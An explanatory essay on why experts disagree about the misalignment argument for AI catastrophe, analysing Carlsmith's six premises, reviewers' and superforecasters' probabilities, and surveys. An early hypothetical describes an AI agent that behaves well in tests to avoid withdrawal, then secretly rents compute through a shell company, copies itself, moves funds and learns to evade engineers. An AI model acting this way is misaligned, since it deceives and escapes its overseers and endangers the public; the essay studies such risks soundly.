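# Where experts disagree along the argument for AI catastrophe

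## The argument in outline and the people who dispute it

The misalignment argument for AI catastrophe holds that people will build AI systems that plan and act more capably than humans do, that the builders may fail to give those systems the aims they intend, and that humanity could then permanently lose control of its future. Misalignment here means that an AI system pursues aims its designers or users did not intend. The worry is about as old as computing, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener expressed it.

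People who have spent years on the question disagree enormously about how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) quotes the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of doom at 99.99%, and Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs, who thinks it a lot less likely than a nuclear holocaust. We can't tell from these estimates which parts of the argument each man accepts, so we have to examine the parts separately.

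### From a deployed system to catastrophe

The following case is imaginary, but its mechanisms all come from Carlsmith (2021), *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, the most widely reviewed version of the argument. During a pandemic, a company trains an AI agent to design vaccines and to run the laboratories, suppliers and budgets that the work requires. The company rewards the agent for results, which it can measure, but it cannot see what the training has made the agent aim at. In this example, the agent aims at a high recorded success rate, which is close to what the company wants but not the same. The agent understands its situation well enough to predict that the company would withdraw a system with that aim, so it behaves well in every test. Some of the engineers have doubts, but the company deploys the agent because people are dying and a rival is about to release its own.

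Once deployed, the agent has access to money, computers and contractors, and more of each would help protect its success rate from interference. It rents computing power through a shell company and runs copies of itself there. Engineers catch one copy moving funds and penalise it, which mostly trains the system to avoid the kinds of theft that engineers catch. Other firms run similar agents with similar faults. By the time anyone understands the scale of the problem, the copies operate much of the infrastructure that people would need to remove them. The only remedy left is something like shutting down the internet, which no government will do. Humans no longer control what happens next, and they may not survive if they fight over it.

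Carlsmith does not treat this ending as inevitable, and stresses how much would still have to happen for a system that seeks power to get it. In August 2026, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) still judged current capabilities insufficient for a loss of control, though it found growing evidence for each of the capabilities involved.

Carlsmith divides the argument into six premises, which fall into four stages:

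1. Capable agents (premises 1 and 2). People become able to build, at a price they can afford, AI systems that plan, understand their situation and beat the best humans at work that confers power. They also have strong incentives to do so.
2. Alignment (premise 3). Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways turn out much harder to build than systems that would, but that look good enough to deploy.
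3. Power-seeking (premise 4). Some deployed systems gain or keep resources, access or influence that people did not mean them to have, and do enormous damage in the process.
4. Loss of control and its outcome (premises 5 and 6). People fail to stop this, nearly all of humanity permanently loses power, and the result is an existential catastrophe: human extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects.

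A skeptic can reject the argument at any of these stages. In the vaccine case, one might think that the company would do better with narrow tools than with an agent, that ordinary training would get the aims near enough right, or that banks and security staff would notice the shell company. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, sorts the published critics along these lines. Some doubt that the technology is feasible in time, some question whether the worst forms of disempowerment would come about, and a few deny that a future without humans would be a catastrophe. Thorstad challenges instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different final goals would share sub-goals such as survival and gaining resources. Much of the support for the alignment and power-seeking stages rests on this thesis.

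Other critics don't dispute any stage of the argument. *Examining popular arguments against AI existential risk* reconstructs what it calls the Distraction Argument, the complaint that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms AI is doing now. That complaint could be right or wrong whether or not the premises of the argument for catastrophe are true.

Dividing the argument into four parts is a convenience. The philosopher John Hawthorne and co-authors use two premises, that AI systems will become extremely powerful and that if they do, they will destroy humanity. The *International AI Safety Report* uses three factors: capabilities, the propensity to use them harmfully, and a deployment environment that gives the opportunity. The number of parts matters when people assign probabilities to them, because multiplying many moderate probabilities gives a very small one.

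### The probability of a chain

A conditional probability is the probability of one claim on the assumption that another is true. Suppose a traveller has to change trains on the way home. The first train runs late on 30 evenings out of 100. On half of those 30 evenings the traveller misses the connection, and on 40% of the evenings when both things happen there is no later train. The 30 evenings shrink to 15 and the 15 to 6, so the chance of ending up stranded in this way is 6%. In symbols:

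P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

0.30 × 0.50 × 0.40 = 0.06

The rule follows from the definition of conditional probability, P(B given A) = P(A and B) / P(A). Multiplying both sides by P(A) gives the two-step version. Treating "A and B" as a single claim and repeating the step for C extends it to three. Longer chains work the same way, with each new claim conditional on all the earlier ones.

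It is easy to use the wrong probability. The traveller might miss the connection on only 16% of all evenings, including those when the train is on time. Using 16% where the rule requires 50% would give a risk of about 2%, a third of the right answer. This mistake is harder to notice with AI. To estimate the probability of the last stage, a person has to imagine a world in which capable agents exist, alignment has proved hard, and misaligned systems have already done enormous damage. An everyday sense of how well society copes with faulty products does not account for those conditions.

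Carlsmith makes each premise conditional on the ones before it so that their probabilities can be multiplied. Thorstad restates the premises as unconditional claims, which suits a philosopher who wants to examine them one at a time. But multiplying the probabilities of unconditional claims gives the probability that all of them are true only if the claims are independent, and these plainly aren't.

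Experts' estimates of the risk can depend heavily on what they are asked to assume. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) asked experts how likely an AI-related catastrophe is by 2100. The median expert gave 2% if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid.

### What a single number hides

Two people can agree on the overall probability and on almost nothing else. Give Ana and Ben one number for each stage, in order, each conditional on the earlier stages:

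Ana: 10% × 80% × 80% × 80% ≈ 5%
Ben: 90% × 80% × 70% × 10% ≈ 5%

Ana doubts that anyone will build such agents. Ben expects people to build them and expects the agents to go wrong, but he trusts people to stop them. If a survey recorded only their final probabilities, the two would appear to agree. If the agents were built, however, Ana's probability would jump to 51%, while Ben's would rise only slightly, to just under 6%. They would also differ on the value of spending money on alignment research or on emergency powers to shut systems down.

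Two people can also disagree about only one stage and reach very different totals. Someone who shares Ben's first three numbers but gives 80% for the last ends up at 40%, eight times Ben's figure.

Experts do seem to disagree about particular links in the argument. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025) used a group of language models to break down what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast said about AI into chains of premises. It found 87 optimistic and 106 pessimistic conclusions about existential risk, and the opposing chains diverged mainly over forecasts and causal claims, rarely over present facts. LeCun and Yampolskiy, for example, agree on the current state of the technology and regard extinction as equally unacceptable, but they differ on how fast capability will arrive and whether people could recover from failures. One podcast is a narrow sample, and about three quarters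 of the conclusions relied on at least one unstated premise that the models had to infer. Still, the result is encouraging for anyone who hopes evidence could reduce the disagreement, since evidence can bear on forecasts and causal claims.

### Who disagrees, and what they know

No profession has expertise in every step of the argument. Machine-learning researchers build and test the systems, so they have the most authority on what current methods achieve and how training goes wrong, but they may not know the argument itself. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, most of them academics, and found that 63% had either never heard of instrumental convergence or heard only the name. AI safety researchers, who work on alignment and on detecting dangerous behaviour, knew such concepts well but were slightly weaker on the harder parts of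 ordinary machine learning.

Field also found that answers clustered around two views, AI as a controllable tool and AI as an uncontrollable agent, and that the least concerned people were the least familiar with safety concepts. Field interprets this as a gap in knowledge that better explanation might close. But it could also be that people who find the argument convincing go on to read about it and take jobs in AI safety, while the unconvinced do something else. Carlsmith acknowledges this kind of selection among the friends and colleagues with whom he discusses the subject. The survey can't separate the two explanations, and it included only about ten safety researchers, most of them from a single fellowship.

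Superforecasters are generalists with a record of high accuracy on short-range questions. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, which reports a 2022 tournament, contrasts that record with domain experts' subject knowledge as a different basis for claiming to know about the future. Superforecasters are practiced at weighing evidence and noticing how often predicted upheavals fail to happen. Nobody knows whether this skill extends to forecasts for 2100, because nobody has a track record over that long a period.

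Forecasting studies often label people "skeptics" or "concerned" according to whether they give a low or a high probability of AI catastrophe. These labels tend to overlap with profession. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, nine of the eleven skeptics were superforecasters, while all eleven concerned participants were domain experts recommended by staff of the funder Open Philanthropy and members of the effective altruism community. The two camps in that study therefore also differed in occupation and social circle. The word "skeptic" can also mislead, since one member of that camp wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk".

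Philosophers can check whether the conclusion follows and whether a word has changed its meaning along the way. Thorstad, for example, distinguishes the claim that power would be useful to many agents from the much stronger claim that they would pursue it to the point of disempowering humanity. He compares this to his own case, in which money would be useful to him but he does not rob banks. Economists know about incentives, competition and how fast firms adopt new technology, which all affect whether people build agents and how widely they use them. Policy researchers study how governments and companies respond to danger, which is the subject of most of the argument's last stage. The closest thing to a direct measure of their views is *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, a survey of national-security professionals by the Institute for Security and Technology (IST). Its respondents had little confidence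 in the current or proposed measures for constraining AI systems.

### Which catastrophe

People also give probabilities for different events. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (September 2026) reported two figures from people at Anthropic. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science team, gave over 10% for human extinction within the next decade. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had given 25% for things going "really, really badly". Amodei's figure is higher, but it covers a much wider range of outcomes and has no time limit, so the two figures don't show which man is more worried.

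People often treat four different outcomes as one. Extinction is the narrowest, and Greaves argues in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that it leaves out cases that matter to people who study existential risk. Collapse means that civilisation falls and, in the strictest definitions, never recovers. Rosenberg and colleagues define an existential catastrophe as either extinction or an "unrecoverable collapse", in which world output stays below $1 trillion a year, or the population below 1 million, for at least a million years. Under permanent disempowerment, large numbers of people could live on, perhaps even in comfort, but without any power over their future. The fourth outcome is the death of a tenth of humanity, which the Forecasting Research Institute defines as the death within five years of more than 10% of the people alive at the start of that period. Today that would mean over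 800 million deaths, though humanity could eventually recover completely.

If eight billion people lived comfortably under AI systems they could not overrule, that would very probably be an existential catastrophe according to Carlsmith, but not under the definition that Rosenberg and colleagues used. Some surveys combine several outcomes in one question. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) asked researchers about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", so a respondent who expects everyone to die can give the same answer as one who expects everyone to live on without power.

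The same forecasters give very different probabilities for different outcomes. In the 2022 tournament, the median domain expert gave a 20% chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 and a 6% chance of extinction. The median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%.

### Routes outside the chain

AI could also bring disaster without following these four stages. People could deliberately misuse a powerful system, for example to make a biological weapon. Alignment has not failed in such cases, at least from the user's point of view, because the system does what the user wants. Carlsmith leaves these cases out of his estimate. Humans could also gradually lose influence. *Gradual Disempowerment*, by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, describes risks from many societal systems "each individually moving away from human influence and control" (quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future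 of AI*, 2025). In this scenario, people hand over one decision after another because machines do the work better or more cheaply, even if no system ever seeks power.

The *International AI Safety Report* calls this passive loss of control, as opposed to active loss of control, in which AI systems undermine the people overseeing them. Misalignment does not guarantee the active kind either. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) point out in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* that people might keep control of a misaligned system if their safeguards were good enough.

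These routes make surveys harder to interpret. In one version of its question, *Thousands of AI Authors* asked about catastrophe from "future AI advances", which covers misuse, gradual decline and every other route. Another version asked about "human inability to control future advanced AI systems", which is much closer to the misalignment argument. Only answers to the second kind of question can be compared, even roughly, with the product of the four stages' probabilities. From here on, "the argument" means the misalignment argument unless another is named.

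## Six premises and the probabilities reviewers gave them

Carlsmith wrote his six premises so that people could disagree with them one at a time. Twelve invited reviewers and twenty-one superforecasters gave probabilities for all or most of them. Nearly all of these figures date from 2021 to 2023, when AI agents could do far less than they can now, so the probabilities for the first premise are probably the most out of date.

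### Which systems, and which claims

The premises are about a particular kind of AI system, which Carlsmith calls APS, for "Advanced, Planning, Strategically aware". A system has to meet three conditions to count:

- Advanced capability: it outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that give significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, engineering, hacking, military or business strategy, and persuasion.
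- Agentic planning: it has objectives, uses a model of the world to plan how to reach them, and acts on the plan.
- Strategic awareness: its model is accurate enough to show what would follow from gaining or keeping power over people and their surroundings.

AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, makes plans but isn't an APS system, because it models only the game. A language model that writes an excellent business plan on request doesn't qualify either, unless it wrote the plan to promote some objective of its own. The definition is deliberately broad in other respects. An APS system doesn't have to match people at everything, improve itself or keep the same goal in all circumstances, and some APS systems might not be very threatening.

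The six claims below closely follow the original wording. Each has a deadline of 2070, and each after the first assumes the earlier ones are true.

1. Timelines: it becomes possible and financially feasible to build APS systems.
2. Incentives: there are strong incentives to build and deploy them.
3. Alignment difficulty: it is much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways, on any input they would meet if deployed, than to build ones that would, but that are at least superficially attractive to deploy.
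4. High-impact failures: some deployed APS systems meet inputs on which they do seek power in unintended ways, because of problems with their objectives, and collectively cause more than about $1 trillion of damage in 2021 dollars.
5. Disempowerment: some of this power-seeking scales, in aggregate, to the point of permanently disempowering nearly all of humanity.
6. Catastrophe: that disempowerment is an existential catastrophe.

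Premise 2 uses "incentives" in a slightly odd sense. If people want tables, and the only tables anyone can make are flammable, then there are incentives to make flammable tables, even though everyone would prefer ones that aren't. Companies could therefore have incentives to build strategic planners even if they don't want planners.

Premise 3 is that aligned systems will be harder to build than misaligned ones that people would still want to deploy. This is easy to misread as the claim that alignment is hard, but premise 3 could be false even if alignment takes decades of work. For example, misaligned systems might misbehave so openly in testing that nobody wants to deploy them.

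Carlsmith chose 2070 mostly to keep the question concrete. He wanted a date that he and many of his readers could expect to live to see. The probabilities depend on the date, but the main arguments don't.

### How the product comes to 5%

The table shows his original probabilities and how the total shrinks as each premise comes in.

| Premise | Probability | Running product | Main reason it might be false |
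|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Timelines | 65% | 65% | The technology may take longer |
| 2. Incentives | 80% | 52% | Specialised tools may do the work without planning strategically |
| 3. Alignment difficulty | 40% | 20.8% | Training may remove most power-seeking, and testing may expose the rest |
| 4. High-impact failures | 65% | 13.5% | Earlier accidents may prompt a response, and nobody wants a trillion-dollar mistake |
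| 5. Disempowerment | 40% | 5.4% | People may contain the damage |
| 6. Catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | A future that AI systems run might still be a good one |

At the fourth row, the cumulative probability that AI systems seeking power do at least $1 trillion of damage by 2070 is 13.5%. Damage on that scale would be terrible, roughly six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, but far short of the end of human control. The 40% for premise 5 reflects that gap, and also that the estimate is conditional on things having already gone this badly.

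Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for cases of AI power-seeking that don't fit one of the premises. For example, someone might build APS systems out of curiosity, without any strong incentive. His low-end and high-end guesses for the premises gave totals from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind.

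He also worried that the number of premises might affect the result, so he tried a version with only three: people can build APS systems (65%), aligned ones are much harder to build than misaligned ones that are still attractive to deploy (35%), and the misaligned ones disempower humanity on a catastrophic scale (20%). These multiply to just under 5%. He chose the numbers to be consistent with the longer version, so the agreement between the two is weaker evidence than it looks.

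In May 2022 he added a note saying that his estimate had risen above 10%. He gave no new figures for the separate premises, so we can't tell which of them changed. He was still concerned in November 2025, when he left Open Philanthropy to help design the character of Anthropic's Claude models. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025), he puts the probability that the technology destroys humanity's entire future at "double-digit". That could mean anything from 10% to 99%, and he gives no deadline or list of premises, so it isn't strictly an update of the 5%.

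### What the invited reviewers gave

Open Philanthropy asked philosophers, forecasters and AI researchers to review the report in draft or after publication. Ten of the twelve who published their reviews answered in a form that fits one table. The table shows their answers as percentages, ordered from the lowest overall figure to the highest.

| Reviewer | 1. Timelines | 2. Incentives | 3. Alignment difficulty | 4. High-impact failures | 5. Disempowerment | 6. Catastrophe | Overall |
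|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| David Thorstad | 75 | 20 | 0.1 | 30 | 0.5 | 98 | 0.00002 |
| Ben Garfinkel | 30 | 80 | 15 | 50 | 30 | 75 | 0.4 |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | 25 | 80 | 40 | 65 | 20 | 50 | 0.5 |
| David Wallace | 10 | 80 | 30 | 95 | 75 | none given | 2 |
| Anonymous software engineer | 90 | 50 | 80 | 10 | 90 | 70 | 2 |
| Christian Tarsney | 55 | 80 | 50 | 40 | 50 | 80 | 3.5 |
| Carlsmith (2021) | 65 | 80 | 40 | 65 | 40 | 95 | 5 |
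| Neel Nanda | 65 | 50 | 70 | 63 | 64 | 98 | 9 |
| Ben Levinstein | 75 | 65 | 65 | 80 | 50 | 90 | 12 |
| Eli Lifland | 65 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 80 | 95 | 30 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 77 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 95 | 98 | 65 |

Thorstad's total probability is about one in five million because he gave 0.1% to alignment difficulty and 0.5% to disempowerment. He thought the report lacked a positive argument for instrumental convergence, and he doubted that any loss of power would be permanent. He was, however, more confident than Carlsmith that people will be able to build APS systems.

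Tarsney, a philosopher, gave estimates close to Carlsmith's. He was a little more hopeful that people would avoid trillion-dollar failures. He also raised an unusual doubt about premise 6: in some of the worlds where AI systems take power, humans perhaps ought to have given it to them.

Lifland, a forecaster, accepted Carlsmith's probabilities for the premises on timelines and catastrophe and gave higher ones for the premises in between. He mainly objected that the premises lead readers to ask whether a particular system will disempower humanity. He thought they should ask how likely the world is to reach a state in which no company or government deploys such a system, which is hard to achieve when many of them could. Carlsmith agreed that such a state matters, but he thought that estimating the chance of a good future more broadly would bring in too many other issues, such as misuse of aligned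 AI and disasters unrelated to AI.

The highest estimate came from Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about this risk. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares (2021) used the three-premise version and gave 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. He thought 77% was a bit low, and that most of the remaining hope lay in the technology taking longer than he expected.

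Soares expects the decisive abilities to come from high-quality thinking, with little need for factories or armies at the start. He thinks a system with an internet connection could get money anonymously and hire people to synthesise molecules for it. He also expects sudden jumps in what such systems can do, since a design for a tiny machine that is 90% right does not have 90% of the effect. Carlsmith replies that aeroplanes improved gradually after first flights of only a few hundred feet. He adds that stories of AI takeover become harder to tell without nanotechnology, biotechnology or unlimited hacking. Soares is also pessimistic because he expects governments and companies to respond so poorly that they could fail even if alignment turns out not to be very hard.

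Wallace, a philosopher of physics, is in much the same position as Ana in the earlier example. His total is below Carlsmith's only because he gave a 10% chance that anyone can build APS systems by 2070. If that becomes possible, his other answers imply a 17% chance of permanent disempowerment, while Carlsmith's imply about 8%. A reader who now regards premise 1 as nearly certain should rank Wallace's total well above Carlsmith's, provided the other answers would stay the same. But those answers might change. Soares, for example, said he would give humanity much better odds if AGI came after 2070, so for him an earlier date also changes the probabilities of the later steps.

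### What the superforecasters gave

The invited reviewers mostly knew the subject already, and several worked on it. Good Judgment, a company that organises superforecasters, ran a second set of reviews to find out what experienced generalists thought of the same premises. Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith's employer, funded it. Twenty-one superforecasters, of whom Good Judgment classed ten as AI experts and eleven as non-experts, read the report and answered on their own in September 2022. Good Judgment then put the questions on a platform where other superforecasters joined them and they could challenge one another. Everyone could update their forecasts one last time in May 2023, and the final figures are the medians of those last forecasts.

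| Group | 1. Timelines | 2. Incentives | 3. Alignment difficulty | 4. High-impact failures | 5. Disempowerment | 6. Catastrophe | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts, 2022 | 75 | 89.5 | 65 | 13.5 | 13.5 | 20 | 0.15 |
| Non-experts, 2022 | 60 | 82 | 40 | 40 | 15 | 96.5 | 0.35 |
| All 21, 2022 | 67.5 | 85 | 50 | 30 | 13.5 | 76.5 | 0.3 |
| Final medians, May 2023 | 80 | 90 | 58 | 25 | 5 | 40 | 1 |
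| Carlsmith, 2021 | 65 | 80 | 40 | 65 | 40 | 95 | 5 |

(The medians for 2022 leave out the few answers that were blank or not a single number.)

The first three premises are that people will be able to build dangerous agents, will want to, and will find aligned ones much harder to make. The superforecasters' final medians are higher than Carlsmith's figures on all three, and multiply to 42%, compared with 21% for his. The superforecasters are much more doubtful than he is about what would happen next. Their medians for the last three premises multiply to 0.5%, while his figures multiply to 25%, about fifty times as much.

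The AI experts and the non-experts arrived at similarly tiny overall probabilities, but they judged the individual premises differently. The experts gave higher probabilities to the first three premises and a much lower one to premise 4, the trillion-dollar failures. On premise 6, whether permanent disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe, the median expert gave 20% and the median non-expert nearly 97%. Each group had only ten or eleven people, so replacing one or two of them could shift a median a long way, and individual answers to premise 6 ranged from 0.1% to 100%. Still, it's odd that the groups differed so much more on a question about values than on the questions about machines.

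Carlsmith lowered his own estimate slightly when he saw the results. The written arguments hadn't persuaded him, and he wasn't sure how far to trust superforecasters on questions about the distant future. He also felt little need to defer to anyone's forecasting record on premise 6, since he regards it as mostly a matter of ethics.

### Dividing a gap among the premises

It is possible to say more exactly how much of a disagreement comes from each premise. Call two people A and B, write a₁ to a₆ for A's probabilities and b₁ to b₆ for B's, and let P_A and P_B be the two products. Dividing one product by the other gives

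P_A / P_B = (a₁/b₁) × (a₂/b₂) × … × (a₆/b₆)

A logarithm turns multiplication into addition, so

ln(P_A / P_B) = ln(a₁/b₁) + ln(a₂/b₂) + … + ln(a₆/b₆)

Dividing both sides by ln(P_A / P_B) makes the right-hand side add up to 1. The share of the gap that belongs to premise i is therefore

share of premise i = ln(aᵢ/bᵢ) / ln(P_A / P_B)

Lifland's six probabilities multiply to 30.0% and Carlsmith's to 5.14%, a ratio of 5.84, and ln(5.84) is 1.765. On premise 5, Lifland gave 80% and Carlsmith 40%, a ratio of 2. Since ln(2) is 0.693, premise 5 accounts for 0.693 / 1.765, or 39%, of the gap on a log scale. Alignment difficulty, where Lifland gave 75% and Carlsmith 40%, accounts for another 36%, high-impact failures for 18%, and incentives for 7%. Timelines and catastrophe contribute nothing because Lifland and Carlsmith gave the same answers.

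Counting in percentage points would be simpler, but the result would depend on the order of the changes. If Carlsmith adopted Lifland's figure for premise 5 first, his total would rise by about 5 points. If he adopted it last, after all of Lifland's other figures, his total would rise by 15. The change doubles the total in both cases, so its size on a logarithmic scale is the same.

The same calculation for Thorstad and for the superforecasters' final medians gives these shares of the gap with Carlsmith:

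| Premise | Lifland | Thorstad | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Timelines | 0% | −1% | −6% |
| 2. Incentives | 7% | 11% | −4% |
| 3. Alignment difficulty | 36% | 48% | −12% |
| 4. High-impact failures | 18% | 6% | 30% |
| 5. Disempowerment | 39% | 35% | 65% |
| 6. Catastrophe | 0% | 0% | 27% |

A negative share means the two sides differ on that premise in the opposite direction from their totals. If the superforecasters had differed from Carlsmith only on the first three premises, they would have given catastrophe a higher probability than he did.

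The disempowerment premise accounts for at least a third of the gap in every column. For Soares, on the three-premise version, the claim that deployed misaligned systems go on to disempower humanity accounts for 55% of the difference. Alignment difficulty is the other large contributor for Lifland and Thorstad, whose estimates fall on opposite sides of Carlsmith's. The superforecasters are less worried than Carlsmith even though they think alignment is more likely to be hard than he does, so evidence that it is hard would not address the reason they are less worried.

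### What the figures leave out

A group's medians for different premises need not come from the same person, so the product of the medians can differ from the median of each person's own product. For example, three people might judge two premises. The first gives 90% and 10%, the second gives 50% and 50%, and the third gives 10% and 90%. The median for each premise is 50%, so the product of the medians is 25%. But the three people's own products are 9%, 25% and 9%, which have a median of 9%.

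In Good Judgment's first round, the medians for the six premises multiply to about 0.9%, but the median of the individual superforecasters' products is about 0.14%. That second figure covers the twenty of twenty-one who gave enough numbers to calculate a product. In May 2023 the product of the premise medians was instead lower, at 0.2%, than the median overall forecast of 1%. The superforecasters' column in the table of shares therefore describes a composite forecaster, and the shares for individual panel members might differ.

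Some people also gave an overall probability that differs from the product of their answers on the premises. One of Good Judgment's AI experts gave six answers that multiply to 0.4% but an overall probability of 15%. Kokotajlo's answers multiply to 44%, but he gave 65% overall, partly because he suspected that multiplying through many premises pushes the result down. The method of shares works only with the products. With the superforecasters' stated overall probability of 1%, the shares would add up to 196%.

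People who accept the same premise may interpret it differently. One superforecaster gave two complete sets of answers because "strategic awareness" could mean two things. Soares replaced Carlsmith's definition with his own, under which almost any system able to design a working nanomachine counts as a planner. Carlsmith thought that some systems might do difficult work in a more rigid way, much as squirrels bury nuts for the winter without working out what else might help them survive it. If both men say "yes" to premise 1, Soares may be picturing something much more dangerous.

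The superforecasters' answers to extra questions suggest that they too had less capable systems in mind. They gave an 80% chance that APS systems are feasible by 2070, but a 40% chance that AGI exists by then. The thresholds differ, so both figures could be right, though Carlsmith wondered whether they differ enough to justify so large a gap. When asked to assume that AGI exists by 2070, the superforecasters gave a 6% chance that loss of control over it leads to extinction or a drastically curtailed future by 2200. That is several times higher than any probability their answers to the six premises imply. The later deadline must explain some of the difference, and the more capable systems may explain the rest.

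The boundary between premises 4 and 5 also complicates the comparison. The anonymous software engineer gave only 10% to trillion-dollar failures, expecting smaller accidents to prompt corrections in time, but 90% to disempowerment if such failures happened. These estimates are consistent because damage would reach a trillion dollars only if the corrections had already failed, leaving little to stop the rest. Carlsmith thought such damage was more likely but had more hope of avoiding disempowerment afterward, and gave 65% and 40%. By the formula, premise 4 accounts for 229% of the gap between them and premise 5 for −99%, so they appear to disagree sharply in opposite directions. The disagreement looks smaller when the two premises are treated as one claim, that misaligned systems do enormous damage and then go on to disempower humanity. The engineer's probability for that claim is 9% and Carlsmith's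 is 26%.

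## How far apart the overall estimates are

Most surveys ask for a single overall probability and don't ask about the individual premises. Their medians range from well under 1% to 25%, partly because they ask about different outcomes.

| Who answered | When | Outcome | Deadline | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,321 machine-learning researchers | October 2023 | Future AI advances cause extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | None | 5% |
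| 655 machine-learning researchers | October 2023 | The same | Within 100 years | 5% |
| 661 machine-learning researchers | October 2023 | Human inability to control future AI causes the same | None | 10% |
| AI experts in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament | June to October 2022 | AI causes human extinction | 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters in the same tournament | June to October 2022 | AI causes human extinction | 2100 | 0.38% |
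| 59 AI safety leaders | February 2026 | Human extinction or permanent human disempowerment, from any cause | 2100 | 25% |

The safety leaders' median is 66 times the superforecasters', but their question was much broader. It covered disempowerment as well as extinction, and AI did not have to be the cause. One safety leader put extinction itself below 10% and saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which might not make the future bad. The cleanest comparison in the table is between the two groups in the tournament, who answered the same question at the same time and differed by a factor of about eight. However, the tournament closed a month before ChatGPT came out, so their estimates are old.

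### What machine-learning researchers answered

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, has surveyed machine-learning researchers four times since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports the 2023 survey. The team wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at one of six leading venues in 2022, offered each of them $50, and got 2,778 responses. Each respondent saw one of the three extinction questions in the table, chosen at random.

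Half the respondents gave 5% or less on the broadest version of the question, but the mean was 16.2% because a minority gave very high numbers. Depending on the version, between 41% and 51% gave at least 10%. In another question, researchers assumed that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and divided 100% probability among outcomes from extremely good to extremely bad. Even among those who thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, 48% gave at least 5% to extremely bad outcomes such as extinction.

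For the two questions that AI Impacts had also asked in 2022, the medians were the same as before, at 5% and 10%. Over the same period, the researchers' forecast for machines that could do every task moved from 2060 to 2047. Neither question had a deadline, so an earlier arrival did not have to raise the answers. But anyone who thought safety depends on having enough time to prepare should presumably have become more worried, and the medians don't reflect any such change.

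AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024. In July 2025, Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, wrote in a reply to *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* (AlexChalk, 2025) that the results should be out soon. The 2023 figures were still the standard reference in November 2026, when *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) compared them with 241 language models' answers to the same question.

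### Four months of argument

The 2022 tournament tried to get more considered answers. The Forecasting Research Institute recruited 169 people, 80 of them superforecasters and 89 of them experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biological risks and related subjects. Everyone forecast the risk of extinction from several causes by 2030, 2050 and 2100, and answered a selection of shorter-range questions. Participants typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament, according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), compared with about 15 minutes for a respondent to the AI Impacts survey.

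The superforecasters and experts first made forecasts alone. The organisers then put them in separate teams, superforecasters in some and experts in others, and asked them to revise their forecasts. Next, the organisers merged the teams so that superforecasters and experts had to argue with each other. Finally, each team saw what the others had concluded and could revise once more.

The organisers could not wait until 2100 to pay participants for accuracy, so for the long-range questions they used reciprocal scoring, which rewards participants for predicting what other participants will forecast. The hope is that people who are good at this are also good at predicting real events. There is some evidence of this for short-range questions but none for questions about 2100, and the method could reward someone for knowing the conventional opinion. The organisers also paid bonuses for written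 explanations that persuaded others.

*Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the two groups were further apart in percentage points on AI than on any other risk, and that few participants, even among the most active, changed their minds. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, argue that this would be puzzling if participants had been weighing evidence methodically, but less so if they had been looking to confirm what they already thought. As evidence, they report that the people most worried about AI gave extreme long-range forecasts but not extreme short-range ones, and overestimated how worried other participants would be.

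Participants who commented on the announcement gave more mundane explanations. They had argued in comment threads with a dozen mostly anonymous usernames. Feedback could take more than a week, and one participant had forgotten the question by the time it came. Another had wanted to set up calls to discuss the disagreements in depth. I don't think we can tell from the tournament whether the participants were stubborn or the format was bad, though a smaller follow-up in 2023 gave people better conditions for arguing.

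The superforecasters still thought the subject important despite their low number. When the organisers asked how to divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to prevent existential risks, both groups gave AI the largest share.

### How the short-range forecasts turned out

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers, and the organisers scored them. The results, in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, include four measures of AI progress. The table shows the average probability each group had given to what happened.

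| AI result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of knowledge across many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long passages | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups underestimated AI, and on every line the experts gave the outcome more than twice the probability that the superforecasters did.

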